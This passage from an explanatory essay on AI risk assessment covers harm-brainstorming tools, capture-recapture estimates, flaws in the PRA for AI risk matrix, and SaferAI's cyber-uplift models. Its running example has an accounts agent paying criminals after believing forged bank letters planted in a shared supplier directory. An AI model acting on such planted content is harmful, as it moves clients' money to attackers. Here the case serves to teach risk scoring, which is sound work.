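Many guides include examples, which can inspire people but also narrow their thinking. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested whether the choice of examples matters. They divided 40 young chatbot users into 11 teams, gave each team a report with the same number of example risks, and asked it to identify more risks using the Futures Wheel. Five teams received risks that AI practitioners had identified in earlier workshops. The other six received risks from a network of language model agents, each playing someone with a stake in the chatbot, such as a parent, a pharmacist or a policy maker. These six teams identified more risks, including more systemic ones.

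The result suggests that teams tend to think of threats similar to their examples. If every example in a guide for the accounts agent involved a thief, the team would probably think of more thieves and might miss the unpaid lorry drivers. But all 11 teams had examples, so the experiment can't show whether a team with none would have done better or worse.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), a study of 45 people, found that participants named a wider range of harms when the exercise included speculative storytelling. This gives some support to the story-writing step in dark speculation, although naming a wider range of harms doesn't necessarily improve estimates of risk. The researchers repeated the survey with language models in place of people and found a similar pattern. This adds little evidence about human imagination, because a model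 can reproduce what people typically write without showing what they would overlook.

### Tools that suggest harms

AHA! and Farsight are tools that use a language model to suggest what harms an AI product might cause, for people who are planning or building it. Zhou and colleagues think such tools treat the model as a single expert and tend to list risks that are plausible and severe but generic. For the accounts agent, such a tool might list "privacy breach" and "biased decisions" near the top and not mention approval limits.

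*Farsight* (2024) reports a randomised study with 42 people at Google, most of them software engineers and product managers. Each person first spent ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes listing harms from a system that detects toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's questions about possible harms with a taxonomy of 20 harm categories. Finally, they spent ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser, again without help.

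On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers suspect that the guide was tiring to use. If so, people who have worked through a long taxonomy of 61 aspects could have little energy left for the scenarios, and its designers may not notice.

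In a separate comparison, 28 people used the written guide for one task and a version of Farsight for another. They listed about four more harms with the software. Part of that gain is to be expected because the count included harms that the model wrote and the participant kept. The gain in the final exercise is stronger evidence that people had learned something, because they did that exercise without the tool.

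To compare quality, seven raters judged the 989 harms from all the exercises without knowing which tool had produced them. Average likelihood and severity did not differ significantly between the tools. However, the raters barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the comparison could easily miss a real difference in quality.

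The researchers also recorded participants reasoning aloud. At first, most began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more of them began with who would use the system and why. More also considered people who never use the system, and harms that lead to other harms. An assessor who thinks this way is more likely to notice that an accounts agent could harm a haulage firm's drivers.

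Govers and colleagues also tested AI help within teams. For the chatbot, teams with an AI tool listed 96 risks and teams without one listed 80. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42. Raters found the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible and severe, but no more novel. The gains were smaller for the kidney system, where the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use but not significantly more plausible or severe. The researchers suggest that people need to know a subject to make good use of a model's suggestions about it.

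Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. People's own ideas were more often about systemic and long-term risks, while the AI's ideas were mostly about what a model can or cannot do. Teams tended to use the AI when they were stuck or short of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

Each combination of system, method and AI help had only one team, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from differences between the teams' members. The statistical tests compared ratings of individual ideas, which makes the sample look much larger than ten teams.

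### Matching a list against another list

If no complete list of threats exists, a researcher can compare a tool's output with someone else's list. Zhou and colleagues used a list of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had brainstormed about a chatbot companion in eight workshops. Their systems' output matched 108 of these risks, or 44%. By this rough measure of coverage, a team relying on the output alone would have missed more than half of what the practitioners thought of.

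A risk that no practitioner had mentioned could not raise a tool's score in this comparison, because it had no match. Zhou and colleagues used the matched risks to score their network against simpler ways of prompting a model, and reported that it scored about 1.1 points higher than a single model for novelty on a five-point scale. One of the most novel risks by this measure came from the agent playing a parent, which suggested that users would rely on the chatbot too much and fail to develop real friendships. The researchers note that earlier literature already describes this harm.

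Car manufacturers have much better lists of hazards. Under ISO 26262, an international safety standard, engineers write down how a vehicle function could fail and in what situation. They then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid it. These ratings determine a risk class. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such analyses from industry and gave nine leading language models the same task.

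The models often wrote plausible accounts of hazards but left out the details that made them dangerous. Losing the brakes, for example, is much more dangerous on a steep mountain road than in a parking space. The models were also poor at choosing the risk class. The best scored 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues found that the models often misjudged whether the driver could still avoid the harm.

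A scenario for the accounts agent would have a similar omission if it read "the agent pays a fraudulent account" and didn't mention that the approval screen hides the account number. A reader would probably accept that sentence because nothing in it is false.

Checking whether each risk on a list is correct does not show which risks are missing, since a list containing only one risk would score 100% if that risk were correct. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), annotators judged 93% of the risks a language model had written to be correct, though agreement among them was only 25%.

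Some researchers also ask experts to look for omissions. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model do a HAZOP study of a portable system for producing drinking water, then asked system experts to review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Such a review can find a missing hazard only if a reviewer thinks of it. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment knew cars very well but still did not fully notice that the ignition was missing. Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote their own lists before reading the model's.

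### Estimating how many threats remain

The overlap between two independent lists of threats gives an estimate of how many threats are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

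Suppose team A finds 40 threats to the accounts agent and team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B has found half of team A's threats. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 threats are half of the total, so there are about 60:

N ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, which leaves about 10 unfound.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that each threat is equally easy to find. If both teams use the same taxonomy and the same language model, they will tend to find the same threats, which makes their search look more thorough than it was. With 25 threats in common instead of 20, the estimated total falls to 48, and only three threats seem to remain unfound. In the extreme case, if a shared prompt never leads either team to consider accidents, the estimate leaves them out entirely.

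Differences in how hard threats are to find can distort the estimate even more. The agent might really face 150 threats, 18 of them so obvious that both teams list them. If team A finds 22 of the other 132 and team B finds 12, about two would be on both lists by chance, since 132 × (22/132) × (12/132) = 2. The teams again have 40 and 30 threats with 20 in common, so the formula again gives 60. But 100 threats remain unfound, not the 10 that the formula implies.

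The estimate can also be too high. If one team uses SaferAI's method and looks for attackers, while the other uses HAZOP and looks mostly for accidents, they might find only five threats in common. The estimate would then be 240, mainly because the teams were looking for different kinds of threats.

Someone also has to decide which threats count as the same. Team A might write "the agent pays an invoice twice" and team B "a supplier sends a reminder and the agent pays again". If the judge accepts four more pairs like this as matches, the overlap rises from 20 to 24 and the estimate drops from 60 to 50. Even sorting risks into broad categories is hard. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tested a language model on risks that people had already classified. One entry described an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators never intended. The model classified it under malicious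 use, but the people had put it under system safety and failures.

The exercise could still help a company decide whether another session is worthwhile. If two teams with different backgrounds, guides and models find very few of the same threats, many more probably remain. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is complete. The formula also counts a double payment and an emptied bank account as one threat each, so its estimate doesn't show whether the ten missing threats are trivial or ruinous.

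### Comparing scenarios with what later happens

In the studies of brainstorming about AI, researchers mostly judge the quality of ideas by asking people how likely, severe or novel a harm seems. Almost none waited to see which harms occurred. A rater who has never heard of a split payment might call it implausible, which would lower the score of a team that had correctly identified the threat.

Comparing a list of hazards with later accidents can reveal types of harm that the list missed. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, which failed in several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Someone could check the designers' original list of hazards and see that this one was missing. For AI, researchers can compare published lists of risks with harms that have already happened. *The AI Model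 Risk Catalog* is subtitled "What Developers and Researchers Miss About Real-World AI Harms". To find out whether a particular guide would have helped, researchers would also need to compare teams that had worked with and without it before the harm occurred.

Computer security offers a faster test. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so they can often prove that a weakness is real by exploiting it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled study of 40 participants. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose which one in each pair would work with a language model. All participants had eight hours in the same test environment, and the researchers used fixed rules to decide which findings were distinct and how severe they were.

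In the paper that introduced PRA for AI, Wisakanto and colleagues report feedback from experts rather than a controlled comparison. Experts can say whether the procedure is clear and its categories make sense, but they can't tell from reading it how many more scenarios a team would find by using it.

A trial with the accounts agent would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could build a copy of the agent with 20 known weaknesses, including the store that accepts forged letters and the approval limit that ignores split payments. They could then randomly assign 30 teams to work from a blank page, a HAZOP table or the 61 aspects, all with the same time limit. The number of weaknesses each team found would directly measure its coverage, at least for the kinds of weakness the researchers had thought to include.

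## Scoring scenarios in bands of severity and likelihood

After a brainstorming session, the accounts agent's team might have a hundred scenarios and time to study ten. In the PRA for AI framework, assessors rank scenarios by assigning each a severity band and a likelihood band, then looking up the pair's risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table. Engineers call such a table a risk matrix. It is quick to use, and one scale can cover both a large theft and a world war. However, critics have shown that risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order.

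### Six levels of severity

Wisakanto and colleagues define six harm severity levels, HSL-1 to HSL-6. Each level has a threshold number of deaths and roughly equivalent thresholds for other harms, including financial damage, lost jobs and environmental damage.

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | A bad multi-car crash |
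| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | A third world war |

The death thresholds come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it, and the eighth to thirteenth are 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and 233. The formula for the top of level n is

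Top of HSL-n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, level 4 at about 3.5 million and level 5 at about 503 million. Each of these figures, rounded, is the threshold for the next level. The formula gives about 117 billion deaths for level 6, more than ten times the number of people alive.

Wisakanto and colleagues used Fibonacci numbers because they wanted the gaps between levels to widen, since the effects of AI can cascade through society. The numbers have no particular connection with disasters, and the starting point was chosen to give practical thresholds. The most severe levels therefore have the widest bands. HSL-5 covers a 140-fold range of deaths, compared with roughly 20-fold for HSL-1.

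Two of the other thresholds look like misprints. At most levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage. At that rate, the threshold for HSL-4 should be $400 billion, not $40 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which is given as an example of HSL-3, did more than $100 billion of damage and so would belong in HSL-4 under the printed threshold.

The thresholds for job losses start at 300 people out of work for at least a year and reach 12 million at HSL-4. The figure for HSL-5 drops to 15,000, although the pattern of the other levels would put it at about a billion. An assessor who followed the printed figure would give an AI system that put 15,000 people out of work the same severity as the Second World War. Assessors need to correct these thresholds before using the table, especially because many AI scenarios involve money or jobs but no deaths.

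### Likelihood levels and risk levels

There are nine likelihood levels, from LL-8 for common events to LL-0 for practically impossible ones. Each level from LL-8 down to LL-1 covers a tenfold range of probability. The table below shows the risk level for each combination of likelihood and severity.

| Likelihood | Probability | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
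| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
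| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to single numbers because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would suggest precision that nobody has. They point out that people find it hard to tell low probabilities apart. Few assessors could defend choosing 1 in 30,000 over 1 in 50,000, but an assessor might have good reasons to think the probability of a theft is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. Bands of fixed width also save assessors from setting a separate margin of error for every estimate.

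A rough estimate is often enough when the harm is very large. Multiplying a 1-in-10,000 chance by 3.5 million deaths gives 350 expected deaths. If the true probability were ten times lower, the result would still be 35, and few people would ignore either number.

A band avoids false precision, but the assessor still has to choose a probability range, even if they know very little. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers and risk analysts don't have to ask experts for a probability, and promotes other ways of expressing uncertainty about AI.

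The band also doesn't show how sure the assessor is. One person might choose LL-6 after careful testing, while another chooses it because it lies in the middle of everything that seems possible. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to write down their uncertainties, but leave formal error bars to future research.

The uncertainty grows when a scenario has several steps. Suppose an assessor can say only that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%. The probability of all three then lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a range that covers LL-3, LL-4 and LL-5. The risk level could be 4 or 5 at HSL-4, and 2, 3 or 4 at HSL-3.

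### Scoring the poisoned document

The €200,000 loss in the poisoned-document scenario is too small even for HSL-1, so a version that reached HSL-2 would need many victims. Suppose the agent's developer runs a shared directory of suppliers' bank details, which all its customers' agents consult. A criminal gets a forged letter into the directory, and 1,500 companies each send €200,000 to the wrong account, for a total loss of €300 million.

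The team could assign these invented probabilities to the steps:

1. The directory accepts the forged letter: 0.3.
2. The agents believe the letter and prepare the payments: 0.05.
3. The payments go through before anyone raises the alarm: 0.002.

As before, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. This is LL-4, and with HSL-2 it gives a risk level of 2.

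However, this is the probability for one forged letter. If criminals send 1,000 such letters in a year, and each has the same independent chance of success, the yearly probability is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The likelihood level is now LL-7 and the risk level is 5. Nothing about the agent has changed, but the team has counted a year of attempts instead of one.

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider the number of opportunities in the assessment period. But their explanation of the likelihood table gives "1 in 10" as a 10% probability *per attempt*, and many of its examples are single attempts, such as one roll of a die or one lottery ticket. An assessor who compared one forged letter with one lottery ticket could easily choose LL-4 here. The team should therefore write "3% in one year, assuming 1,000 forged letters" next to the level.

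The result also depends on assuming that the attempts are independent. The team's 0.002 might mean that two in every thousand waves of false payments slip through by chance. Or it might mean that the team is 99.8% sure the banks' checks would stop every wave, however many times criminals tried. In the second case, at least one of 1,000 letters would almost certainly get through the first two steps, but the yearly probability of the loss would be only about 0.2%, which is LL-6 and gives a risk level of 4. If criminals learned from their failures, the probability could be higher than 3%.

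### Checking the examples

The likelihood table includes reference examples to give assessors a feel for each level. Several come from coins, dice and five-card poker, so anyone can check them:

| Event | Probability | Level in the table | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | LL-7 | LL-6 |
| Two sixes on two dice, three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | LL-6 | LL-4 |
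| Straight flush on the first deal | about 1 in 72,000 | LL-5 | LL-4 |
| Four of a kind on the first deal | 1 in 4,165 | LL-4 | LL-5 |
| Royal flush on the first deal | 1 in 649,740 | LL-3 | LL-3 |
| Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | LL-2 | LL-2 |

The straight flush and four of a kind seem to have changed places. The dice example is the most misleading, because the event is nearly 50 times less likely than the lowest likelihood in its band. An assessor who thought a €300 million theft was about as likely as that run of sixes would choose LL-6 and get a risk level of 4, when the correct level would be 2.

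The scale also has a gap. LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no level. The examples for LL-1 include winning a major lottery jackpot with a single ticket, but the chance of winning the American Powerball jackpot is about 1 in 292 million, which falls in the gap.

Probably no one can estimate such small probabilities for an AI system, but the gap between LL-0 and LL-1 could still affect a score. A scenario that would kill 500 million people has a risk level of 6 at LL-1 and 0 at LL-0. The safest choice is to use LL-1 for anything in the gap and keep LL-0 for events that are "provably impossible", as the table describes one of its examples.

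These mistakes are easy to correct and don't undermine the idea of using bands. But the examples are meant to calibrate the assessors, so an error in one could affect the score of every scenario they compare with it.

### Can a risk matrix rank risks correctly?

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of risk matrices, shows mathematically that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem known as range compression. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

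*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example by Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent". The small spills are "negligible" in severity, so their risk is medium, while the weekly spill is at least "marginal", so its risk is high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill.

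*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), an Eight to Late blog post for project managers, explains the geometry behind such mistakes. On a graph with severity along the bottom and probability up the side, all risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Wherever the curve crosses from one cell into another, risks with the same expected loss fall in different cells, and some risks just above the curve may get a lower rating than others just below it.

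Cox therefore proposed a modest requirement called weak consistency, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The PRA for AI table easily meets this requirement if risk is measured in expected deaths. A scenario at risk level 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths. At risk level 0, even a 1-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone alive amounts to less than 0.01 expected deaths.

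Cox added two further conditions. A small increase in risk must not cause a jump straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour, at least in the red and green categories. Cox proved that a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours then has only one acceptable design, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the rest are yellow. JPT's *Risk management*, an article from the oil industry, reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

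Cox's proof assumes that both scales start at zero. In the PRA for AI table, the LL-0 row reaches zero probability, and all its risk levels are 0, as the proof requires. The left column starts at one death, so its risk levels can rise to 4 without breaking the rule.

The table does worse when the risks are closer together. At the lower limits of their bands, two of its cells compare as follows:

| Cell | Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Risk level |
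|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-5, LL-5 | 3.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 350 | 6 |
| HSL-3, LL-8 | 700 | 1 in 10 | 70 | 7 |

The smaller risk gets the higher risk level because the steps on the two scales are unequal. Going from HSL-3 to HSL-5 multiplies the deaths by 5,000 and adds two to the risk level, while going from LL-8 to LL-5 divides the probability by only 1,000 but subtracts three. Together, these changes raise expected deaths fivefold but lower the risk level by one. Leaving LL-0 aside, this is the largest such reversal in the table at the bands' lower limits, so by that measure the risk levels follow expected deaths fairly closely.

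But real scenarios are not all at the lower limits of their bands. A 1-in-1,200 chance of 300 million deaths means 250,000 expected deaths and has a risk level of 6. A 1-in-8 chance of 800 deaths means 100 expected deaths and has a risk level of 7. A company that dealt with the highest risk levels first would address the second scenario before the first, although the first has 2,500 times as many expected deaths.

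A decision-maker might still choose to deal with a probable disaster before an improbable catastrophe. That would fit poorly with the views of Wisakanto and colleagues, who stress that a catastrophe can deserve attention even if its probability is far below 1%.

Range compression is just as serious. The cell for HSL-5 and LL-5 covers 350 to about 500,000 expected deaths. In the forged letter scenario, if criminals sent 10,000 letters a year instead of 1,000, the probability of the €300 million theft would rise from 3% to about 26%, but the risk level would still be 5.

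Cox also argues that matrix categories are a poor basis for deciding how to spend money on safeguards. In the PRA for AI table, a safeguard that cut the probability of the theft from 9% to 1.1% would not change the likelihood level. Another that cut it from 1.1% to 0.9% would lower the likelihood level from LL-7 to LL-6 and the risk level from 5 to 4. A manager who had to show a lower risk level would have a reason to buy the less effective safeguard. Krisper describes similar pressure in the car industry, where moving a borderline hazard from the highest safety class to the next one down can halve the development effort.

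Cox's harshest criticism is that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. An AI system's risks may well follow this pattern, with many small payment errors and a remote chance of disaster. This doesn't mean that the PRA for AI table performs worse than chance, because how often a matrix goes wrong depends on its design and on the risks people enter into it. Nobody seems to have tested this one on a realistic set of AI scenarios.

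Tenfold likelihood bands should help separate scenarios whose probabilities differ widely. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) found that a matrix with logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value, can separate hazards of very different sizes better than one with evenly spaced scales. An evenly spaced likelihood scale, with bands of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on, would put almost every catastrophic AI scenario in its lowest band.

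Logarithmic scales are also easy to misread. A reader of the framework could assume that HSL-4 is twice as bad as HSL-2, but its threshold in deaths is 2,000 times higher. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about hypothetical floods, using either a matrix or a short text. People given a matrix did not always understand the risks better than those given the text. When a scale had unequal steps, people understood more if the labels grew in the same way as the values, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The experiments measured how well people read a matrix, not how well assessors fill one in, but they suggest that a report to the company's directors should print "40,000+ deaths" and not just "HSL-4".

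Cox also objects that two people can rate the same risk differently because its severity is uncertain. A forged letter in the shared directory might reach 75 companies or 1,500. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by allowing several pairs of severity and likelihood levels for one scenario. The team could record a €15 million loss at HSL-1 and a €300 million loss at HSL-2, each with its own likelihood.

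Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices lead to better decisions. Weather services also use matrices to decide on warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) list several problems with this practice, including the lack of objective ways to check the results, and propose a framework for issuing such warnings and evaluating them consistently. Assessors of catastrophic AI risks lack the kind of record that lets a weather service compare its warnings with many storms.

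Krisper concludes that organisations should stop using risk matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each quantity and combine the ranges in a computer simulation, which produces full probability distributions. This avoids range compression and keeps the uncertainty visible, but the ranges for a new AI system would still come mostly from judgement.

Krisper also objects to calculating with scale labels, such as multiplying a risk of 3 by an impact of 2, because the resulting 6 has no clear meaning. The PRA for AI table mostly avoids this, since assessors multiply probabilities and use the levels only to look up the result. A team that has worked out "3% a year, €300 million" has more information than "level 5" contains. If it keeps those figures next to the level, it can check the order of any two scenarios before deciding which to deal with first.

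### Keeping the highest score

Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend that a team carry out the assessment. Each member first scores the scenarios independently. If the scores differ widely, the members compare their reasons and may revise their scores, in a procedure adapted from the Delphi method. For the forged letter, they might discover that one member had scored a single letter and another a whole year of letters. They don't have to agree, but the team records the highest score that remains after the discussion.

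This rule is meant to prevent underestimation. If only one of five assessors knows how criminals get large payments past a bank's checks, an average would mostly reflect the four who don't, even if they found no fault in the specialist's reasoning. The Australian government's guidance on AI, *Inherent risk assessment*, has a similar rule that assessors who are uncertain or disagree should choose the higher rating.

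However, the highest of several estimates will often be too high. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to choose the correct band, the one above or the one below. A single assessor has a one-in-three chance of choosing a band that is too high. The chance that the highest estimate is too high rises to 70% with three independent assessors and 87% with five. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but larger teams will still tend to report higher risks.

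The framework applies the same rule to scenarios. PRA for AI describes a report card that shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, such as reasoning, and the highest for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues want to keep many minor scenarios from hiding a severe one. If the report card gave an average, a hundred scenarios about late payments could easily make an emptied bank account look less serious.

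But a maximum can't fall as the team writes more scenarios. Suppose the accounts agent presents no risk above level 5, but assessors mistakenly put one scenario in fifty at level 7. A team that writes 50 scenarios has a 64% chance of reporting a 7 for the whole system, while a team that writes five has a 10% chance. A developer who looked less carefully for threats would therefore tend to report a lower risk level. This is a problem because Wisakanto and colleagues also want people to use the framework to compare systems. A fair comparison would need teams of similar size, with similar time and guidance, and someone would have to check the scenarios that set the maximum.

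The rule can also make the total risk look too small, because moderate risks do not add up. Imagine that an AI system has 40 independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance per year of killing at least 700 people. Each scenario is HSL-3 and LL-6, so the highest risk level on the report card is 5. But the chance that at least one of them happens within the year is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. If the team had recorded "one of these 40 disasters" as a single scenario, the likelihood would be LL-8 and the risk level 7.

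Dividing a scenario into smaller ones can have the opposite effect. If the €300 million theft has a 3% yearly probability, the team might split it into four versions, each with a different kind of forged document and a yearly probability of 0.75%. Each version is then LL-6, and the highest risk level falls from 5 to 4, although the danger to the company and its fellow customers is unchanged.

The workbook helps users notice such effects by counting the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, and PRA for AI tells them to read the report card together with these counts and the written scenarios. A reader who saw 40 scenarios in the cell for HSL-3 and LL-6 would know that a risk level of 5 was too low for the system as a whole. However, the reader could not just add the 40 probabilities, because the taxonomy's categories overlap and the same theft might appear under several of them. To calculate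 the total risk, the team would have to remove the duplicates, decide which scenarios share a cause, and go back to the probabilities and losses behind the levels.

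## Turning scenarios into probability distributions of damage

Even a record such as "3% a year, €300 million" doesn't show how uncertain its two figures are. SaferAI's method gives each quantity a range and combines the ranges into a probability distribution of yearly damage. Murray and colleagues, whose way of choosing attack scenarios came up earlier, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
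2. Break each one into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of every factor when attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, meaning measurable facts about AI systems, such as benchmark scores, from which to infer part of the risk.
5. Ask experts how far each factor would rise if attackers had an AI system with a given score. This increase is the uplift.
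6. Combine the estimates into a distribution.

### Four factors multiplied together

For a deliberate attack, the method multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups try to fool accounts agents with forged bank details. Each group makes five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is

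200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year

AI could affect any of these factors by drawing new groups into the business, letting each group work faster, making the forgeries more convincing or helping criminals find richer victims. If it raised every factor by half, the damage would be 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times as high, or about $101 million a year. An expert who considers one factor at a time may think 1.5 is a cautious estimate and not notice that four such estimates imply a fivefold increase in damage. Four estimates of 2 would imply a sixteenfold increase.

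When a damage estimate is the product of four factors, the errors in those factors multiply too. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each factor lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess. Suppose also that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, so a factor is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the four errors are independent, some of them cancel out. The spread of the logarithm grows with the square root of the number of factors, so it doubles, and the 90% range for the product extends by a factor of 3² = 9 either side of the best guess. If the errors all move together, none cancel and the factor is 3⁴ = 81.

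| Errors in the four factors | Low end | Median | High end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $2.2 million | $20 million | $180 million | $49 million |
| Moving together | $0.25 million | $20 million | $1.6 billion | $710 million |

The averages are far above the median because a few very large values pull them up. Two analysts could therefore agree on every best guess and range but report average damages that differ by a factor of 14, only because they disagree about whether the errors are linked.

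If forgeries work better than anyone expected, more groups are likely to take up the crime, and each is likely to try more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which probably makes their ranges too narrow.

### Baselines for nine cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state stealing secrets, and measured harm in dollars. They picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine can't show that it raises the risk of most cyberattacks.

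To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK. This framework groups hackers' techniques under 14 "tactics", or goals, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving from one computer to others.

The baseline figures came from police and security agencies, security companies, consultancies and the press. Most of the data covered the previous two or three years, when few criminals had useful AI. As late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks the researchers later used.

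These data have serious gaps. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often hide a breach to protect their reputation, so nobody knows how many attacks fail for each one that succeeds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that industry reports may also exaggerate a threat to increase demand for protection.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether reviewers would catch errors, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who can spot a planted error may still miss a mistake that most experts in the field share.

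### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

The best evidence about uplift would come from experiments that compare people's attacks with and without AI. But these experiments are expensive, and their results soon go out of date. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can run them on a new model, so SaferAI uses them as its key risk indicators.

Murray and colleagues chose two cybersecurity benchmarks from more than 20, picking ones that models had not yet mastered and that used realistic tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and a model has to find, exploit or repair each one.

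The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they used the time the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result. They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

For each task, experts estimated a risk factor, such as the probability that criminals would break into the network if they had full use of an AI system that could solve this task but nothing harder. Solving a task meant succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts were supposed to consider everything else such a system could probably do, as well as its skill at the task. Their answers give five points on a curve that relates benchmark performance to one risk factor. When a new model appears, an analyst can use its score to read the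 factor off the curve without consulting the experts again.

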